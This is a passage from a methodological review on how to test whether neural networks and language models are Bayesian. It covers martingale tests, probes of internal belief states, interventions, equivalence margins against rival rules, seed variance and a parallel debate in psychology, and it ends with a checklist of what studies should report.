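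### The martingale test on language models

Falck and colleagues introduced the martingale property as a test of whether language models perform Bayesian inference in context. They gave six models, released between 2020 and 2023, a list of coin tosses and a statement that the tosses were independent draws from one distribution. Each model then continued the list, usually 200 times.

The test uses two statistics calculated from the continuations. The first is the difference in the share of heads between the first and second halves of a continuation, which should average zero. The second measures whether a generated toss is as closely related to the next toss as to one several places later. The same statistics, computed for an exact Bayesian predictor, give the expected range, and a model fails if its value lies outside that range.

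With 50 observed tosses and 25 generated ones, most models stayed within the range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for coins of bias 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent with 100 generated tosses. When the data were draws from a normal distribution, all models tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main setting. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the observations were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

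A further test measured the spread of the biases estimated from different continuations. This spread should shrink as more tosses are observed. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than for the exact predictor, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the exact predictor. The continuations were only half as long as the context, so the spread exaggerates the uncertainty about the bias. After 25 heads in 50 tosses, the posterior standard deviation of the bias is 0.069, but the share of heads in the next 25 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.121. To account for this, Falck and colleagues apply the same procedure to the exact predictor.

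Their results also show that these tests reveal little about the prior. In one setting with 50 tosses, replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 11), which strongly favours tails, changed the expected range by only about 0.0001. A failure therefore rules out many Bayesian predictors at once, but a pass does little to distinguish between them.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but their evidence supports this conclusion only for predictors that treat the observations as exchangeable. A Bayesian predictor that allows for change over time can fail the martingale test without making any error. With the dealer who swaps coins with probability 0.1, for example, the exact forecast after two heads is 0.701 for the next toss but 0.661 for the one after, because the dealer may swap again. The prompt stated that the draws were independent, which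 should rule out such changes, but a model might not fully account for that statement. This ambiguity does not arise for networks trained on a known exchangeable source, because the training prior requires the martingale property.

### Matching internal states to sufficient statistics

Neither coherence tests nor predictive Monte Carlo can distinguish a lookup table from a network that keeps counts and updates them. Researchers have to examine the network's internal states to do that, as Mikulik and colleagues did for their recurrent networks. In the prediction tasks, each network's memory held 64 numbers, while the exact Bayesian predictor needs only a few, such as the counts of heads and tails.

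They borrowed the concept of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if every state of the second can be translated into a state of the first so that the states still correspond after each input and the machines give the same outputs. For continuous states, they required only approximate agreement. They gave the network and the Bayesian predictor the same sequences and reduced the network's memory to its main directions of variation. They then trained a small neural network on 500 sequences to translate one machine's states into the other's, and tested it on 500 new ones.

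They measured the quality of the translation in two ways. *State dissimilarity* is the mean squared error between the translated states and the target machine's actual states. *Output dissimilarity* is the KL divergence between the original machine's predictions and the target machine's predictions from the translated states.

Translating the trained network's memory into the Bayesian statistics worked well on both measures. Translating the statistics into the network's memory usually gave low state dissimilarity, but the output dissimilarity was not negligible. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that the network's memory distinguishes between histories that the Bayesian predictor treats as the same. For example, the sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give the same counts but may leave the network in different states, and a translation from counts can produce only one state for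 both.

The procedure may also have contributed to the mismatch. When Mikulik and colleagues translated counts into the network's memory, they translated only the main directions of variation and set the rest to their averages. The main directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance in the trained prediction networks, so the translated memory lacked some detail that the output might depend on.

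Untrained networks with random weights often had about the same state dissimilarity as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random network tends to reach a different state after each history, so its memory preserves the history in scrambled form. A flexible translator can then compute the counts from that memory. Low state dissimilarity therefore shows that the sufficient statistic can be recovered from the memory, but doesn't show that the network computes or uses it.

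Requiring a simpler translator reduces this problem but does not remove it. If a memory stored 20 tosses as ones and zeros, even a linear translator could get the number of heads by adding them up. An experimenter should apply the same translator to an untrained network and to the raw inputs to see how much of the translator's success is due to the network's training.

### Linear probes for beliefs

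A *linear probe* predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used such probes on transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. The probes were trained to predict the exact posterior over the source's current hidden state, which they call the belief state, from the residual stream, the vector that successive layers of a transformer read and add to.

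In one experiment by Shai and colleagues, the source had three hidden states, so each posterior was a point in a triangle. The exact posteriors formed a fractal, and a linear probe on the final layer recovered it. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they assigned the posteriors to the wrong inputs, the probe's output collapsed to the centre of the triangle. These controls make it unlikely that the probe created the pattern.

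But a probe might recover the posterior only because it can read the network's prediction of the next symbol. The posterior and that prediction are closely related in this experiment, so the result does not rule this out. Shai and colleagues describe a simpler source in which different posteriors can give the same next-symbol prediction. It repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and an observer joins at an unknown point. After seeing 0, 1, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After 1, 0, the next symbol is either the 0 or the 1 of the fixed pattern, with equal probability. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. However, the symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 in the second.

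To test this, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source with 36 possible posteriors, many of which give the same next prediction. The distances between the exact posteriors explained the distances between the transformer's representations much better than the distances between the next predictions did, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 against 0.31. The network retained information that was unnecessary for the next prediction but necessary for later ones. No single layer contained the whole posterior, which the probe recovered only from all layers together.

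Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network performs Bayesian updating. A network that doesn't represent the posterior linearly might still perform it. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without a linear representation of the posterior.

### Changing the belief inside the network

An experimenter can test whether a network uses a decoded posterior by changing its representation and checking whether the output changes as Bayes' rule predicts. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) did this with a transformer trained on interacting agents, replacing the representation of one agent's belief with the one for a different history and leaving the rest of the internal state unchanged. The edited network's predictions were almost as close to the Bayesian predictions for the new belief as the unedited network's were to those for the original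 one. The study also mixed old and new beliefs in varying proportions, and it interprets the results as evidence that the network has learned how predictions depend on beliefs rather than memorising individual cases.

If the representation of the posterior also contains the next prediction, an edit to it may succeed only by overwriting that prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) identifies this problem in its own experiments. It therefore also changes beliefs in a direction that leaves the next prediction unchanged, and reports that this had a distinctive effect on the models' internal representations.

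The coin task allows a simple version of this test. The forecast is 2/3 after both 3 heads in 4 tosses and 7 heads in 10, so replacing the first pair of counts with the second inside a network should leave its next forecast unchanged. After one more head, however, the forecast should be 0.692 instead of 0.714. A network that stored only the forecast would give the same answer in both cases. The test would be easiest to interpret in a recurrent network, where all information about earlier tosses passes through the memory. A transformer can reread the original tosses at the next step and recompute the counts, so an edit might have no effect even if the network normally uses the stored counts.

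Interventions also need controls, because disturbing a network can change its output regardless of what the edit represents. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) edited a language model's representation of a user's preferences and checked whether its recommendations changed as a Bayesian assistant's would. Adding a random vector barely affected the recommendations, which suggests that the content of the edit mattered. However, changing the recommendations required edits to eight successive layers at 33 positions, so the experiment does not locate a specific step at which the model applies Bayes' rule.

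Such checks are still not routine. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that earlier studies did not always include them and mostly analysed cases covered in training. The transformers it studied represented an approximate posterior on contexts held out from training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a benchmark with known hidden processes that combines several of these requirements. States identified inside a network must predict transitions in new data, and interventions on them must have the expected effects. The benchmark also includes an untrained transformer for comparison, to guard against the reservoir effect.

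## How much agreement justifies calling a network Bayesian?

A researcher who calls a network Bayesian may mean only that its average loss is close to the minimum, or may mean that it stores a posterior and updates it with every observation. These two claims, and two others of intermediate strength, each need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could pass without meeting the next claim |
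|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal loss | A small gap to Bayes on data from the training prior | A rule that adds half a head and half a tail |
| Matching predictions | A distance from the reference, at each context length, that is small compared with the distance of named rivals | A network that fails just beyond its training length |
| Matching responses | Agreement with numbers calculated in advance for changed conditions | A table with the entry $(k+1)/(n+2)$ for every $k$ and $n$ |
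| Internal posterior | A decoded posterior that updates correctly and changes later forecasts when edited | |

On data from the training prior, a gap of exactly zero would also show that the predictions match, because the gap equals the average KL divergence. Real gaps are never zero, and a network with a small gap can still follow a different rule. Under the uniform coin prior, the half-count rule's total expected extra loss never exceeds $\ln\pi-1\approx0.145$ nats for a sequence of any length. Over 256 tosses, that is less than 0.0006 nats per toss, or about 0.1% of the Bayesian predictor's loss. But after two heads, the half-count rule gives a probability of 0.833 for another head, while the Bayesian predictor gives 0.75.

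An internal posterior does not guarantee the other kinds of agreement in the table. A network could keep and update a posterior based on the wrong prior, which would make its loss too high. Anyone who claims that a network computes the exact posterior needs evidence about its predictions as well as its internal states.

### A margin based on the nearest rival

The rivals provide a natural standard for how small a network's distance from the reference must be. By the triangle inequality, a network is nearer to the reference than to a rival if its root mean squared distance from the reference is less than half the rival's. For the coin after ten tosses, the half-count rule has a mean squared distance of 0.000574 from the Bayesian forecast, so the network's must be below a quarter of that, or about 0.00014. This is demanding, because the threshold is about 1% of the average posterior variance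 at that length.

The margin is stricter than it needs to be for a single rival. Let $f$ be the network's predictions, $m$ the reference's and $g$ the rival's, and write $\|\cdot\|$ for the root mean squared difference over the test contexts. The quantity $t$ defined earlier, which is 0 for a network that matches the reference and 1 for one that matches the rival, gives the exact condition:

$$\|f-g\|^2-\|f-m\|^2=(1-2t)\,\|g-m\|^2.$$

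The network is closer to the reference than to this rival whenever $t$ is below one half, even if it also makes large errors unrelated to the rival. Missing the half-distance margin is therefore not evidence that the network follows the rival.

The stricter margin has the advantage of covering rivals nobody has thought of. A network with a root mean squared distance of 0.008 from the reference is nearer to the reference than to any rule more than 0.016 away from it. After ten tosses, that excludes the half-count rule, which is 0.024 from the reference, and the raw share of heads, which is 0.053 away. It does not exclude a rule that adds 0.8 of a head and 0.8 of a tail, which is only 0.009 away. Some rule is always closer to the reference than the network is, so a nonzero error can only support the claim that the network is closer to Bayes than to the rivals on a stated list.

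For full distributions, total variation distance can replace the root mean squared difference because it also obeys the triangle inequality, unlike KL divergence. The half-count rule's average total variation distance after ten tosses is 0.0207, which gives a margin of 0.0103. By Pinsker's inequality, a network meets this margin if its gap to Bayes at that length is below 0.00021 nats.

If a rival makes the same predictions as the reference, the margin is zero and no network can meet it. This happens in the bijection task, where the even-spread rule's predictions for new inputs are identical to the reference's.

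### Testing for equivalence

Many comparisons end by reporting no significant difference between the network and the Bayesian predictor. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a small enough test will miss almost any difference. Suppose a coin network's forecast after ten tosses is always 0.02 higher than the Bayesian forecast. Its mean squared distance from that forecast is 0.0004, nearly three times the margin. If an experimenter compares the two predictors' squared errors on 2,000 prompts, the difference has a standard error of 0.00038 and will not be significant about 82% of the time.

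*Equivalence testing* presumes that the network and the exact posterior differ until the data show otherwise. The experimenter fixes a margin before seeing the results and claims a match only if the upper confidence limit for the distance lies below it. Drug regulators use the same logic to decide whether a generic medicine is close enough to the original. In the example, the upper 95% limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and the faulty network would pass only about 1% of the time. A better network, always 0.008 too high, should pass, but it needs about 63,000 prompts to have a 90% chance of passing. A small experiment therefore makes agreement harder to claim, whereas with a significance test it makes agreement easier to claim.

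Directly measuring the distance between the two predictions takes less work, as before. Ten tosses have only 1,024 possible sequences, so an experimenter can run the network on all of them, weight each by its probability under the prior, and calculate the distance with no sampling error.

Experimenters must choose the margin before they see the results, because almost any result can pass a margin chosen afterwards. This is easy with a margin derived from a rival, since they can calculate it before training anything.

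Feder and Urbanke provide an example of each kind of reasoning. When they changed transition matrices midway through a sequence, the Bayesian predictor's extra loss was twice as large when both changed as when only one did. They report that simultaneous 95% bands for the transformer's departure from this doubling include zero at both depths and at all 14 times they tested after the change. That alone does not establish a match, because wide bands could include zero even if the departure were large. One of these comparisons provides stronger evidence. At depth four, after 1,024 symbols, the departure was 0.005 bits with a standard error of 0.011, so its individual 95% interval runs from about $-0.017$ to 0.027. If changing the second matrix had added nothing to the extra loss from the first, the departure would have been about $-0.173$ bits. The whole interval lies within half that distance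 of zero.

A difference can also be statistically significant but small. On permuted labels, the transformer's loss differed from the Bayesian predictor's by 0.010 bits, or about six standard errors. That difference is certainly real, but a uniform forecast's loss would have differed by about 0.59 bits. With enough test data, every trained network differs significantly from the reference, so whether to call a network Bayesian has to depend on the size of the difference.

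### Seeds, context lengths and worst cases

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise result for one trained network, but it doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Each run starts from a different random *seed*, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. In one of Feder and Urbanke's experiments, predictors had to infer which of three families had generated a sequence. After four symbols, two runs of the same four-layer design had gaps of 0.0052 and 0.0025 bits. If gaps are roughly normally distributed across seeds, the upper 95% confidence limit for the average gap is 0.012 bits, more than twice the larger of the two results. With five seeds and the same mean and spread, the limit would be 0.006 bits.

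Even with a limit on the average error, the next network's error remains uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trained five Mamba networks on the hidden Markov task and report an entropy error of 0.024 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.009 across seeds. Under the same assumption, a sixth network could plausibly have an error of up to 0.045 bits, close to the 0.049 of the transformer that Mamba appears to beat. Even if all five networks passed a margin, the failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level. A study of one network can claim that this network matches the reference, but a claim about an architecture needs several seeds, with the result of each reported.

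The margin depends on context length. In the coin task, the squared margin shrinks by a factor of almost 900 between one toss and 100. If a network's typical error stays at 0.002, it meets the half-distance margin up to 70 tosses and misses it after that. Averaging over lengths would hide the failures at longer lengths, because short contexts contribute most of the average squared distance between the rules. It is better to test each length against its own margin and state the range over which the network passes. Requiring every length to pass needs no correction for multiple tests, because each added requirement makes a false claim of agreement less likely.

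Worst-case errors need more care because they depend on which contexts are included. Under the uniform prior, the least common sequences of ten tosses each have a probability of one in 2,772, so each would occur about 216 times among 600,000 training sequences. The largest error over all ten-toss sequences is therefore a fair test of what the network learned. At 20 tosses, the least common sequences each have a probability of about one in 3.9 million, so the largest error may come from a context that never occurred in training. That error matters for a claim that the network implements a rule, but hardly at all for a claim about its average predictions.

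When there are too many contexts to enumerate, testing a random sample can't rule out rare large errors. If none of 2,000 random contexts produces an error above some threshold, up to about 0.15% of all contexts could still produce one. Such rare failures barely affect the average error, so a report should give the largest observed error and the context that produced it.

### What researchers mean by the word

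Agarwal and colleagues call a model "functionally Bayesian" when its entropy is correct at every position. They argue that the training loss has a unique minimum at the Bayesian prediction and that their tasks leave little room for other distributions with the right entropy. They accept that matching entropy is not sufficient in general. The term is a reasonable description of an input-output function when the full distributions match.

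Their paper also claims that the transformer's layers carry out Bayesian elimination step by step. In the bijection task, removing any one layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold, and removing a single attention head in the first layer was especially damaging. Late in training, the outputs of attention lay along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. These findings fit Bayesian elimination, but also simpler rules. For a new input, the posterior entropy in this task is the logarithm of the number of unused outputs, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by that number. The even-spread rule needs the same number, and removing a layer would damage any computation that depends on all the layers.

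Feder and Urbanke use the Bayesian predictor as a benchmark and state that matching its loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior. They hypothesize that, for a Markov chain, attention could find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what followed them, and a later stage of the network could turn the counts into a forecast by adding one to each. They also suggest testing a design in which the network learns only which observations to select, while the counting is exact and the forecast uses the known formula. Researchers would know this network's internal steps in advance, so they could compare its behaviour with that of an ordinary transformer.

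Aswadi and colleagues want to compare posteriors. They recover the transformer's posteriors by predictive Monte Carlo and describe them as what the transformer believes. "Belief" here can only mean the distribution over latent tasks that the network's forecasts imply. They leave open how their recovered posteriors relate to the ones Shai and colleagues decoded from inside transformers.

Much of this disagreement is about what "Bayesian" means rather than about the facts. All three groups could accept that a lookup table of Laplace's forecasts would be functionally Bayesian and pass the comparison of posteriors, yet compute no posterior.

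The term "Bayesian" is also incomplete without a stated prior, because the networks that Raventós and colleagues called non-Bayesian came close to the Bayesian predictions under a different prior.

### The same dispute in psychology

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience*, Bowers and Davis (2012) distinguished two positions that they thought researchers often confused. A methodological Bayesian uses the optimal solution as a benchmark and makes no claim about how the mind works. A theoretical Bayesian claims that the mind carries out or approximates Bayesian computations. By their definition, a Bayesian algorithm must store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, and multiply the two for at least some alternative hypotheses.

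Read literally, this definition is strict enough to exclude a program that keeps the counts $k$ and $n$ and outputs $(k+1)/(n+2)$, although the counts fully specify the posterior. Such a program represents a posterior only if one accepts a sufficient statistic as a representation.

Bowers and Davis had two main objections to the evidence. The first was that researchers could adjust the prior until the model fitted. For example, a well-known model assumed a prior that favours slow speeds to explain why objects seem to move more slowly at low contrast. Later experiments found that fast objects can seem faster at low contrast, and defenders of the approach replied that a prior which rises again at high speeds would fit those data. The second objection was that researchers rarely compared Bayesian models with simpler accounts of how people do well at a task, even though the two make similar predictions.

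Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that a match with the optimal solution helps explain why people behave as they do, but not how they compute that solution. They compared this with bird flight, where aerodynamics explains what a wing has to achieve without describing muscle and bone. They doubted that anyone held the theoretical position as defined, since exact inference is intractable in most realistic problems. They also rejected the charge that Bayesian models are especially flexible, because other kinds of model have as many adjustable parts and those in Bayesian models are explicit.

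They gave an example of an algorithm that approximates Bayesian inference without looking Bayesian. The algorithm stores past events and averages over those most similar to the present one. The stored events act as samples from the prior and similarity acts as the likelihood, but these terms appear only in the proof that the method works. A coin predictor could do the same with 1,000 stored sequences. About 200 of them would begin with three heads in four tosses, and the fraction of those followed by another head would be about 0.667, give or take 0.033. With more stored sequences, its prediction would approach the one given by Laplace's rule.

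In their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, Bowers and Davis (2012) agreed that some researchers take the purely methodological position but questioned its value. They argued that optimal and merely adaptive solutions are highly correlated, so a Bayesian model contributes something important when it predicts a result that existing non-Bayesian models miss. They also suspected that stating the methodological position clearly would have caused far less excitement.

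The objection about flexible priors is much weaker for networks trained on synthetic tasks, because the experimenter fixes the prior before training. It applies again if the experimenter chooses between a task list and a broad distribution as the prior after seeing which one fits. The "why" explanation is also stronger for networks than for people, because training directly lowers a loss that the Bayesian prediction minimizes. But as the number of training tasks grew, the predictions of the networks trained by Raventós and colleagues moved away from those that minimize the training loss, so the minimum alone cannot explain their predictions.

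The objection about similar rivals applies fully to networks. Feder and Urbanke's permuted labels come close to what Bowers and Davis asked for, because the Bayesian account predicted a persistent loss that a predictor counting transitions between labels would have avoided. But a rule that counts the two coordinates separately predicts almost the same loss. "As if" Bayesian behaviour therefore explains which forecasts to expect from a given prior and how they should change with that prior, but other evidence is needed to choose among the algorithms that produce those forecasts.

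### What a study should report

- Which of the four claims it makes, and the prior that defines the reference.
- What information the reference predictor has, and how the researchers checked its code.
- The paired difference in loss and the distance between predictions at every context length, with standard errors.
- The rivals considered, their distances from the reference on the same contexts, and a margin fixed before the test.
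- The upper confidence limit next to that margin, including where the network fails.
- The result of every training run, and the number of runs.
- The largest error, the context that produced it, and how often that context occurs in training.
- For changed conditions, the Bayesian and rival predictions, calculated before measuring the network.
- For claims about internal states, the same analysis on an untrained network and on the raw inputs, and the effect of editing the decoded posterior on later forecasts.
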